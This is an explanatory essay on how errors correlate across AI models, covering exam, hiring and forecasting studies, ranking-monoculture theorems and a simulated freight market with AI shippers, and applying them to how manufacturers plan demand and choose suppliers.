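The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of how correlated their errors are, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that answer multiple-choice questions with four options, each right 95 percent of the time with independent errors, agree on about 90 percent of the questions. Two other models are each right half the time, also independently, and always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, yet they agree on only 50 percent of the questions.

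*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. This rate has to be compared with the rate expected if the models picked wrong answers at random, which is a third on four-option questions and about 13 percent on a harder test where most questions had ten options.

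That measure suits questions with a few fixed answers. For numerical forecasts, the usual method is to subtract the outcome from each forecast and correlate the differences, called residuals. Kim and colleagues did this for AI ratings of job applicants, using human ratings in place of an outcome. Spiro did it for forecasts of events, subtracting 1 from the probability if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. He also reported each model's average error, which is necessary because a correlation leaves out shared bias.

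The ratio that Bommasani and colleagues used, which compares joint failures with the number expected by chance, has a different drawback in that it also depends on how often each system fails. For two systems that always fail together, the ratio is 10 if each fails on 10 percent of cases and 100 if each fails on 1 percent. The correlation is 1 in both cases, which makes it the better measure for comparing planners of different accuracy.

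Firms' orders are harder to compare than their forecasts, because firms should order more when demand really rises. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with AI traders, which should buy when a share is underpriced. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, they gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap between price and true value, then removed that response and correlated what remained. The same could be done with orders for winding machines by removing the part that later demand justified. Some of the remainder may still be sensible, as Ross and colleagues note of their traders, so a high correlation in it would be a reason to look closer but not proof that the firms made a common mistake.

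A further test can show how much of the correlation comes from shared difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models label 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labeled. He used disagreement among the people to measure each item's difficulty, then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept the effect of difficulty and broke any other link between the models. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so most of it came from something other than shared difficulty. The test could understate shared difficulty if some items are hard for AI models but easy for people. The same test for motor makers could shuffle errors among years of similar volatility.

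All of these methods need many outcomes. If two firms compare ten years of annual forecasts and find a correlation of 0.3, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Adding products or regions helps less than it seems to, because a recession affects them all in the same year. Correlated errors are much easier to measure in AI models, since researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. One dataset that Kim and colleagues used has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

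## How strongly the errors of AI models coincide

Firms that use the same AI model share its mistakes. It is less clear how much they would gain by using models from different companies. Researchers have studied this with exam questions, job applications and forecasts of world events, but not with a factory's demand forecasts.

### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues first compared models' answers to exam questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which Stanford University runs, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a harder test hosted by Hugging Face, 349 models agreed in 42 percent of such cases, compared with 13 percent at random. Almost every pair of models agreed more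 often than chance would predict.

Some of this agreement is easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. A firm that used one of these two models to check the other would have caught almost none of the errors on those questions.

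On the Hugging Face test, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

The third dataset is closer to a business decision. Twenty models rated how well 60 resumes fit 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs by hand. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Fit is partly a matter of opinion, so the models' ratings may differ from the researchers' in similar ways without being wrong.

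Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the rest, the grading model tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A firm that asked a second AI model to review its planner's forecast could likewise be falsely reassured if both models made the same error.

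### Newer models

The models in those datasets are old, dating from 2024 or earlier. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of test questions. Nearly all models tend to choose certain wrong options, so for each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway.

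Pairs of models still failed together more often than expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the largest possible excess, the average was between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similar the two models' writing was. These figures can't be compared with Kim and colleagues' results, which look much larger, because Tieman and Markou also counted questions that only one of the two models got wrong, which lowers the rate of agreement.

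Their measure of similar writing could help firms choose planners. They had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to detect how much the models' texts had in common, beyond how often they used each character. On all ten sets of questions, models whose texts had less in common tended to share fewer failures. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of about −0.22, but a buyer could run this comparison before any forecast could be checked against the outcome.

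It is uncertain whether better models are becoming more alike. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), 12 models answered commonsense questions designed around a misleading cue. The weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared the most failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the least in common with the rest. This is a single narrow test, but it used newer models than Kim and colleagues did, and its result points against their finding that more accurate models make more similar errors.

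### Hard questions or a common cause

Like Knight and Leveson's programs, AI models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores differences in difficulty. Difficulty could also explain why accurate models seemed more alike, since they fail on few questions, and those are the ones most likely to mislead every model. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

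Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on the same two leaderboards, with 72 and 451 models. Garg had also worked on the original study. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. These estimates are used to calculate how likely each model is to get each question right. Any correlation that remains in the errors after accounting for these probabilities is more than ability and difficulty can explain.

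Treating every question as equally hard made the models' errors look strongly correlated. Letting difficulty vary removed much of that correlation, and the errors of some pairs of models then coincided slightly less often than chance would predict.

But the same researchers showed that this method can hide a real monoculture. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which average many decision trees, and the researchers expected them to make similar mistakes. When they estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the correlation disappeared, because the method treated any case that all 40 got wrong as hard. When they added models of other types, which disagreed with the random forests on some cases, the correlation reappeared. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on HELM.

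Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide how flexible to make it. They concluded that some monoculture remains on Hugging Face, because the models clustered by developer rather than by subject or overall accuracy. They could not tell whether any remains on HELM, where the models are less varied.

Measuring difficulty from human answers avoids part of this problem. In Kohli's test of nine AI models, difficulty measured this way explained only a small part of the correlation between their errors.

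In a buildout, the reason errors coincide matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If motor makers all overestimate demand in a year that no method could predict well, buying different software would not help them.

### Forecasts of world events

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models came from three companies, yet their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 without the 154 questions where this seemed likely. All three also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

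The figure of 0.77 overstates how much the models' judgments had in common, because Spiro measured errors against outcomes, which depend partly on unpredictable luck. If two people each independently misjudge a fair coin's chance of landing heads by about 20 percentage points, their errors measured against the actual flips will still correlate at about 0.86. This happens because each flip's result shifts both errors in the same direction.

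The human forecasters on Metaculus give a rough idea of how much error was unavoidable. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If all of the humans' error was unavoidable, it would account for about half of the models' error and would by itself produce a correlation of around 0.5 between the models' errors. The models seem to have shared more error than that, but part of the excess may come from missing information, since they had only their training and a short description of each question, while the human forecasters could follow the news.

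Spiro also looked for signs that people were copying the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts shifted toward the models' predictions, but much of that shift was toward the eventual outcome. Once he allowed for this, he could not distinguish the models' influence from zero.

This is weak evidence that there was no influence. If the true effect was the size Spiro estimated, his test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters who were more accurate than these models, so they had less reason to defer to AI than a small manufacturer might have.

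Spiro found that before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five topics are too few to be sure, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. But if he is right, an analyst who reads the same news and reports that the model learned from may be a less independent check than a firm expects.

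Newer forecasting models show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 Metaculus questions to test four leading models and one they had trained for forecasting. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar predictions, while Grok 4 and the model trained for forecasting differed more from the others.

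The researchers then searched for the best combination of five forecasts. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but excluding it lowered the best possible score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other. The researchers compared the models' predictions, not their errors, so some of the similarity may mean that several models were right.

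Combining models would not help if they all made the same errors. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested pairs from 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, some pair of weaker forecasters did at least as well as the strongest one. Each group had about 70 pairs to choose from, so the best pair's result may partly reflect luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

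The gains from combining models were smaller in a test closer to business planning. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 models predicted how new ventures would do before the results were known. A combination of all 20 did worse than the best model alone. Combining two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, raised the correlation between predictions and results from 0.74 to 0.77, an increase that could have been due to chance.

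### What preference training does

Developers usually finish training a language model by showing it pairs of answers and teaching it to favor the one that a person or another model preferred. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) examined how this step affects correlated errors. They asked versions of the same model from before and after this training about common misconceptions, and had them choose between a true and a false answer to each question.

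A model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. The researchers ran each version several times and measured how strongly the errors of different runs correlated. Preference training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger version, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68 to 78 percent.

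In the same study, ten copies of a small Llama model bet against one another in a simulated prediction market. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time. Forty copies did no better than five.

Using different models helped more than adding copies of the same model. Across four small models from different developers, errors correlated at 0.68 on average between two runs of the same model and at 0.40 between two different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

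The experiment compared each model only with itself, so it does not show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike. The questions may also exaggerate the correlation, because many models could have learned the same misconceptions from the internet. The researchers tested models only up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The evidence is stronger for a narrower point, that a firm cannot get many independent forecasts by asking one model the same question repeatedly.

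### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from decisions that companies actually made comes from a study of hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screened job applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

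Pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each role on the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and the vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days. This arrangement resembles that of a planning vendor whose customers share software and some inputs but supply their own records.

The same applicants were rejected repeatedly more often than chance would produce. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected the average 42 percent of applicants, only about 3 percent of people would have been rejected by all four, and almost nobody by all ten. The researchers also made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate. They found more applicants rejected everywhere than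 independent decisions would produce, however many positions people had applied to.

They then analyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. These applicants were rejected everywhere as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections, but the economists designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants vary in ability. Some people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere may have been weak candidates whom any employer would have turned down, much as every model may fail on a hard question. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

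The models shared a vendor but were far from identical. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and 939 applicants received results. Even the least successful was recommended by 52 models. An applicant would have had to apply to about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Training on each employer's own staff had evidently kept the models somewhat different, and training planners on each customer's records might do the same.

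The study also found disparities in individual positions that did not appear in the vendor's overall figures. Under a common US guideline, officials may investigate if an employer selects one racial group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group. Pymetrics met that standard for all applications combined. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions fell short for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. A planning model could similarly have no average bias across all its customers but consistently overestimate demand for one product.

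Kim and colleagues used their resume ratings to simulate a job market. Firms hired the best applicants least often when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### From exam questions to factory orders

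Planners mostly estimate quantities, such as how many motors customers will buy or how many weeks a transformer will take to arrive. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports the closest test of such estimates. In it, 15 open-weight models answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that can only be roughly estimated. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. With this tendency removed, different models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Possible mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

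For a typical model, averaging thirty of its answers reduced the error by only about 2 percent. Independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, they disagreed 93 percent less after three rounds, but the error they shared was almost unchanged. If several copies of a planner discussed a forecast and then agreed on it, their agreement would be little evidence that the forecast was right.

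| Study | Task | Correlation between runs of one model | Correlation between different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough estimates of quantities | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Begin and colleagues | Common misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Spiro | World events | Not measured | 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | Resume ratings | Not measured | About 0.65 |

These figures do not adjust for difficulty, but they roughly suggest that an industry would gain by using four models instead of one, though it would get far fewer than four independent forecasts. Suppose twenty motor makers ask the same question. At Begin and colleagues' correlations, their forecasts are worth about 1.4 independent ones if they all use one model, and about 2.1 if they divide evenly among four. At Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlations, the number rises from 1.1 to 1.5.

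Real planners might do better or worse than the models in the table. Those models answered identical questions, while each firm's planner would also have its own orders and sales history. These differences could make the errors less alike, unless all the planners also relied on the same market report. Many planning systems use conventional statistical methods instead of language models, and these studies provide little evidence about how errors in those systems correlate. A planner with good sales records would also rarely make the large errors common in the Fermi questions, where even the best model got the order of magnitude right only about a third of the time.

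These correlations also affect how much more accurate AI forecasts must be to avoid increasing the industry's total error. If the twenty firms' own errors correlated at 0.3, and they switched to different AI models whose errors correlated at 0.6, each firm's typical error would have to fall by about 26 percent to keep the total from growing. If the firms' errors already correlated at 0.6, any improvement in accuracy would reduce the total. None of these studies measured the correlation between manufacturers' own forecasts. A planning vendor could estimate it if its customers had kept their old forecasts.

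## Why a more accurate shared model can leave firms worse off

Besides forecasting demand, planners recommend suppliers, building sites and designs, and often only one or a few firms can have the best of these. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies to such choices. It shows that firms can be worse off using a shared ranking than using their own less accurate ones.

### Two firms and three suppliers

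The model describes hiring, but suppliers can take the place of job applicants. Suppose that two motor makers each need a winding machine, and that three suppliers can each accept one more order this year. The suppliers differ in quality, and neither firm knows for certain which is best. Each firm can rank them by its own judgment or buy a ranking from a vendor. The firms' own rankings contain independent errors. The vendor's ranking is more accurate on average, but every buyer gets the same list with the same errors. The firms then choose one at a time, in random order. The first picks the top supplier on its list, and the second picks the highest one on its list that is still available.

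The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings, made separately, put different suppliers first, the first supplier on each list is better, on average, than the second supplier on the same list. The firm that orders second then does better with its own ranking than with an equally accurate list that its rival has already picked from. The other condition is that this firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then more likely to leave the best supplier free.

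When both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that each firm does better by buying, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better on average if neither bought it.

The proof compares shared rankings of different accuracy. When a firm's rival has bought the vendor's ranking, the firm does better without it if the ranking is only as accurate as its own, and better with it if the ranking is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well either way. A firm relying on its own judgment does better against a rival that does the same than against one that has bought the ranking, so at this accuracy two firms that both buy do worse than two that both refrain. A slightly more accurate ranking gives each firm a definite reason to buy, and if the improvement is small enough, both are still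 worse off than they would be without the vendor.

Some numbers show how this works. Suppose that the best supplier would save a motor maker $200,000, the second-best $100,000 and the worst nothing. The errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings in which a list becomes less likely with each pair that it puts in the wrong order. For the firms' own rankings, each wrong pair halves the likelihood, so they put the best supplier first 57 percent of the time. For the vendor's ranking, each wrong pair divides the likelihood by about 2.2, which raises that figure to 60 percent. A firm's average saving depends on what both firms do:

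| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival buys the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm buys the shared ranking | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm saves more by buying the ranking, whatever its rival does. But when both buy it, each saves slightly less than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver's trip because each driver has reason to use it.

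When both firms use the vendor's list, the best supplier gets no order 12.7 percent of the time, because the list ranks it last. Each firm's own list ranks the best supplier last more often, 14.3 percent of the time, but the other firm may still rank that supplier highly. With two separate lists, the best supplier gets no order only 11.6 percent of the time. The two firms together would save the most if just one bought the vendor's list, but the other would then have reason to buy it too.

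In this example, the trap exists only when the vendor's ranking puts the best supplier first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Above that range, both firms gain by sharing, and below it, only one of them buys.

### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small losses. In one case with three candidates, the two firms together did about 4 percent worse with the shared ranking, though the candidates' values were centered on zero, which makes a given loss look larger as a percentage. In another case, three firms chose from four candidates with values between 0 and 1, and each firm got 0.551 on average with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it, a loss of 0.2 percent that no manager would notice. They also point out that a candidate's value can be negative, as when an employee costs more than they produce, and that a shared ranking can turn a joint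 profit into a joint loss for some firms.

Sharing a ranking causes no loss under some kinds of error. In the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking fills each place by drawing from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. After the first firm has taken its pick, the next name on a shared list is as good a guess as a new ranking would give, so each firm does best with the most accurate ranking it can get. With 15 candidates and errors that are usually small but sometimes very large, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate one of its own. A vendor that knows how its errors are distributed can easily simulate whether sharing would cause a loss, but these results are for hypothetical errors, and real errors in ranking suppliers or sites could follow another pattern.

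*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) shows that the best total firms could achieve with the advice available to them is at most twice the total they achieve when each firm chooses its own advice. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while Raghavan worked with Jon Kleinberg.)

When firms choose for themselves, firms ahead in the order may have already taken some of the options that would be used in the best arrangement, while the rest are still free. If the taken options are worth at least half of the best total, the firms together have at least half of that total. Otherwise, the free options are worth more than half of it, and each firm could get its part of that value, or something better on average, by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. At equilibrium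 no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

The limit of two is reachable. Suppose many firms choose among a huge number of sites, of which one is excellent, one is nearly as good and the rest are worthless. One shared ranking always puts the excellent site first but orders all the others at random. Another reliably places both good sites near the top, in random positions. Firms would find both good sites if they all used the second ranking. But each firm prefers the first ranking, which guarantees it the excellent site if it chooses first, so the other good site almost always stays empty.

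A factor of two is a large loss for an industry, although Kleinberg and colleagues describe their result as reassuring. The result also requires that the rankings be more likely to put any two options in the right order than in the wrong one. If the right order can be only half as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from two to five. With no restriction on the errors, the loss can grow with the number of firms. In an example that the researchers call unrealistic, twenty firms would get less than a tenth of what they could. The proof also assumes that no option has negative value, which excludes a plant that loses money, and that firms choose their advice freely. The limit would not apply if a lender or a large customer required every supplier to use one planner.

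### What changes with many firms

Sharing a model can do much more harm when there are many firms and they don't choose their own method. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg modeled a market with many employers and many applicants, where each employer scores each applicant with some error. If the employers score separately, an applicant needs only one of them to recognize their quality. As the number of employers grows, an applicant's highest score becomes a reliable guide to their true value, because luck raises almost everyone's highest score by roughly the same amount. In the limit, the employers hire only the best applicants, even though each one judges badly and they share no information. If they all use the same score, adding employers doesn't improve the quality of the people they hire.

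This result requires errors to be independent and very large errors to be rare. If very large errors are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes close to random. Firms' own forecasts are probably far from independent, so separate judgment would help them less than it does in the model. Hedden and Raghavan make this objection and add that firms free to choose their own methods will look for independent information when doing so is profitable. Raghavan, who helped prove the original theorem, now considers the gap it revealed modest.

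### Which choices are rivals

The loss arises only when one firm's choice makes an option less available to others. The clearest case is a building site, such as a plot next to a power station that has room for one plant. If twenty firms rate it highest, only one can build there. The same is true of suppliers with few delivery slots left, where early orders leave less for other firms. If a supplier can easily expand, twenty orders do no harm, and every firm benefits from knowing which supplier is best.

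Twenty firms can build the same efficient motor without using up the design, so a more accurate ranking of designs would usually help all of them. The firms become rivals if the design depends on a scarce magnet, or if selling identical motors makes them compete for the same customers. Firms sometimes gain from making matching choices, such as the voltage of a motor and its controller.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms order in turn, so the second knows at once which supplier is gone. Real firms might spend months negotiating with the same supplier before all but one of them lose out. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studied this kind of crowding among employers that all see the same score for each applicant, the chance that the applicant will pass an interview.

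Suppose two employers can each interview a fifth of the applicants, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both interview the top fifth, and each applicant either passes both interviews or fails both, they hire 18 percent of the applicants together. If they split the top two-fifths, they hire 32 percent. The relative gap widens with more employers and fewer interviews each. When each can interview only a tiny share of applicants, twenty employers that all interview the same top applicants hire about a twentieth as many people as they would if they interviewed different ones.

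Employers that know where the others are looking spread their interviews across more applicants, because a slightly weaker applicant with no other offers is a better prospect than a strong one who has ten. In the cases Baek and colleagues calculated, a central authority assigning every interview would have produced less than 15 percent more hires than these employers made on their own.

But employers can hardly learn from experience which applicants other employers are pursuing. To distinguish with 90 percent confidence between a group of applicants that yields a hire 10 percent of the time and one that yields a hire 15 percent of the time, an employer would need to interview 162 people from each. A motor maker that buys a winding machine every few years would never have enough records for such a comparison. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform supplying the scores has to tell its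 users how crowded each option is. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, similarly found that users do worse with one common quality ranking than with full information about which options suit them.

Copies of one AI planner may also have trouble making different choices from one another. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that, in games where agents would do better to choose differently, learning agents that start out identical remain alike and often settle on a worse outcome. That outcome is unstable once the agents differ, so giving each firm's copy a different starting point might help. The problem may be harder to fix in language models. Ezaki and colleagues cite an experiment in which people varied their choices when the payoffs rewarded it, while the models' choices stayed about as similar as before.

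### Fifty AI shippers and twenty carriers

Ezaki and colleagues tested how AI agents behave when they compete for the same options. In their simulated freight market, 50 shippers each had one load to send every day for 30 days and chose among 20 trucking companies. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made the shippers' decisions. Each shipper had a priority, such as low cost or reliability, and saw each company's price, customer rating, size and specialty. It then ranked its top three.

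The market offered each load to the shipper's first choice, then to its second and third if the earlier ones were full. If all three were full, the load stayed behind and the shipper bore a cost. Together, the carriers could handle 30 percent more than the expected demand, but each had a daily limit. A carrier that turned loads away raised its price the next day, up to a fixed maximum. The experiment included 226 runs under various conditions and about 190,000 choices.

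On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. With the carriers held fixed, the carrier that all three companies' models favored received as many as 38 first choices, or 76 percent. It was a sensible pick for a single shipper because it was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability, but no carrier had room for that many loads.

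The crowding then eased. The three most popular carriers received 79 percent of first choices on the first day, but by the last week their share of recent first choices had settled at about 42 percent. Random choice would have given 18 percent. In one run, the original favorite reached the maximum price within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent. Shippers it turned away tried carriers with few or no reviews, and some of these proved good. The best of them started with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews, carried 81 loads and ended at 0.84, close to its true reliability of 0.90.

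This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and halved their net benefit. By the last week of one run, shippers told to put reliability first were paying 1.48 on average, while those told to put cost first paid 0.50. Paying more gained them nothing in the simulation, because a carrier's reliability affected its reviews but not whether loads arrived.

Ezaki and colleagues then slowed the price changes to see how much they mattered. The favorite carrier lost popularity more slowly, but its share of first choices by day 30 was 15 to 17 percent at every speed. Capacity limits caused most of the spread of demand across carriers, since a full carrier must refuse loads whatever it charges. Prices mainly determined how fast demand spread.

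### Which remedies worked

Dividing the shippers about equally among the three companies' models did little to reduce concentration. The top three carriers' final share averaged 41 percent over five runs with mixed models, compared with 46 percent over ten runs with OpenAI's model alone. The difference could be due to chance, and five runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But if all the models favor the same carrier on the first day, mixing them can't prevent the initial crowding.

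The choice of model mattered more than the mix. When every shipper saw all 20 carriers, the final share was 43 percent with OpenAI's model over five runs and 51 percent with Google's. With Anthropic's it stayed between 25 and 31 percent, even though that model had favored the same carrier on the first day. A firm chooses its AI model for its own reasons, such as cost or convenience, but its choice also affects how crowded the market becomes for other firms.

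Showing each shipper fewer carriers also reduced crowding. With OpenAI's model, the final share stayed below about 31 percent when shippers saw ten or fewer randomly chosen carriers, and rose to 40 percent when they saw fifteen. Much of this effect is mechanical, because a shipper can't choose a favorite that isn't on its list. A planning vendor could do the same by showing each motor maker a random part of its supplier list, but some firms would never see the supplier that suited them best.

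The most effective remedy was to show shippers how much room each carrier had left that day, updated as loads went out. The top three carriers' share fell to 29 percent, lower than in any run without this information, and the shippers' average net benefit rose from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit. This gain did not come from losses to carriers, because the combined benefit to both sides rose from 0.63 to 0.76, mostly from loads that would otherwise have gone undelivered. Shuffling the list, showing each carrier's recent popularity and replacing customer ratings with true reliability made no clear difference. The agents already agreed on which carrier looked best, and they could not learn from better information about quality that it was full.

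The simulation probably overstates the first day's crowding. All 50 shippers had the same instructions apart from their priorities, while real firms would write their own and connect the model to their own records and contracts. The researchers describe the result as an upper limit. But the simulated carriers set prices by a fixed rule. A real carrier could learn which offers AI shippers choose and tailor its own to them, which would increase the crowding.

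### Whether prices and competition are enough

In the freight market, prices and refusals worked because mistakes did little harm and were easy to correct. A shipper that chose badly on Monday could choose again on Tuesday, and there was spare capacity elsewhere. A motor maker whose rivals get a winding machine first may have to wait another ten months, and other suppliers may also be full during a buildout. Prices can still help if suppliers raise them before firms sign, which is more likely if the firms order over several months than if twenty planners recommend the same supplier in the same week.

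Spare capacity didn't always get loads shipped in the freight market either. When all 50 shippers scored the carriers with one fixed formula and could see all 20 of them, only 23 percent of loads went out, compared with about 90 percent when AI models acted as the shippers. The same price rises and capacity limits applied in both cases, but the formula sent everyone to the same few carriers. The AI models' choices varied with the shippers' priorities and with chance, and this small variation may have been enough to keep the market working. A planner that ranks suppliers by a fixed formula, as much conventional software does, could therefore cause worse crowding than a language model.

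Competition should also reward firms that consider options others overlook. If a planner underrates a good supplier, that supplier will have free slots and a reason to offer a low price, and a motor maker with its own engineers could find it. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm can stay in use under such competition only if it is accurate enough to leave rivals little to gain. This seems right for firms that make the same choice often and see the results quickly. It is less convincing for the choice of building sites, since a firm may choose only one or two in a decade and never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out.

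### When the planner also sets prices and allocations

A single planner that assigned suppliers to firms could prevent crowding altogether, because it would know how many slots each supplier had and would never assign more firms than that. Baek and colleagues' results suggest that this would be only slightly better than letting well-informed firms choose for themselves, so a vendor could get most of the benefit by publishing how many slots are left.

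Central assignment also wouldn't recover what firms lose by sharing one judgment. In the example of the two motor makers, the firms did worse when both bought the ranking because the vendor sometimes put the best supplier last and no second ranking existed to correct it. They ordered in turn, so they never chose the same supplier, and a central planner that assigned them the top two suppliers on that list would get the same result. To do better, the planner would have to combine the firms' separate judgments with its own.

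A central planner could also remove the refusals that gave new suppliers a chance. In the freight simulation, unrated carriers got work because the favorites were full and turned shippers away. A planner with the same 30 percent spare capacity could fill the carriers it rated highest and leave the rest, nearly a quarter of total capacity, idle every day. If it had underrated one of the idle carriers, it would get no evidence of the mistake unless it deliberately sent that carrier a few loads.

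A separate problem arises if the planner also sets the firms' prices. Jo et al. (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, modeled firms that use algorithms to predict what each customer will pay. The more closely the firms' predictions were correlated, the worse off customers were. When customers were more sensitive to price, firms had a stronger incentive to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for better coordination. Motor makers might therefore prefer a shared planner because it coordinates their prices, even if they knew separate planners would forecast better. Firms would then not leave a vendor over poor forecasts, as they usually would. Jo et al. add that US antitrust law has largely not considered this kind of coordination, which requires no agreement or communication between firms.

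## What automated trading shows about herding

Investors have let computers buy and sell shares by rule since the 1980s, so finance has a longer record of automated herding than freight or factory planning. Firms can herd without sharing one planner. In the stock market crash of October 1987, the firms involved followed similar selling rules. The quantitative hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 had probably bought many of the same shares.

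### One rule and many sellers

Large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses while still owning shares. They sold some shares when the market fell and bought them back when it rose. Suppose a fund has $100 million and its managers want to keep at least $80 million. Their rule is to hold shares worth three times the $20 million gap, so the fund has $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the fund loses $6 million and the gap shrinks to $14 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund sells $12 million of the $54 million it still holds.

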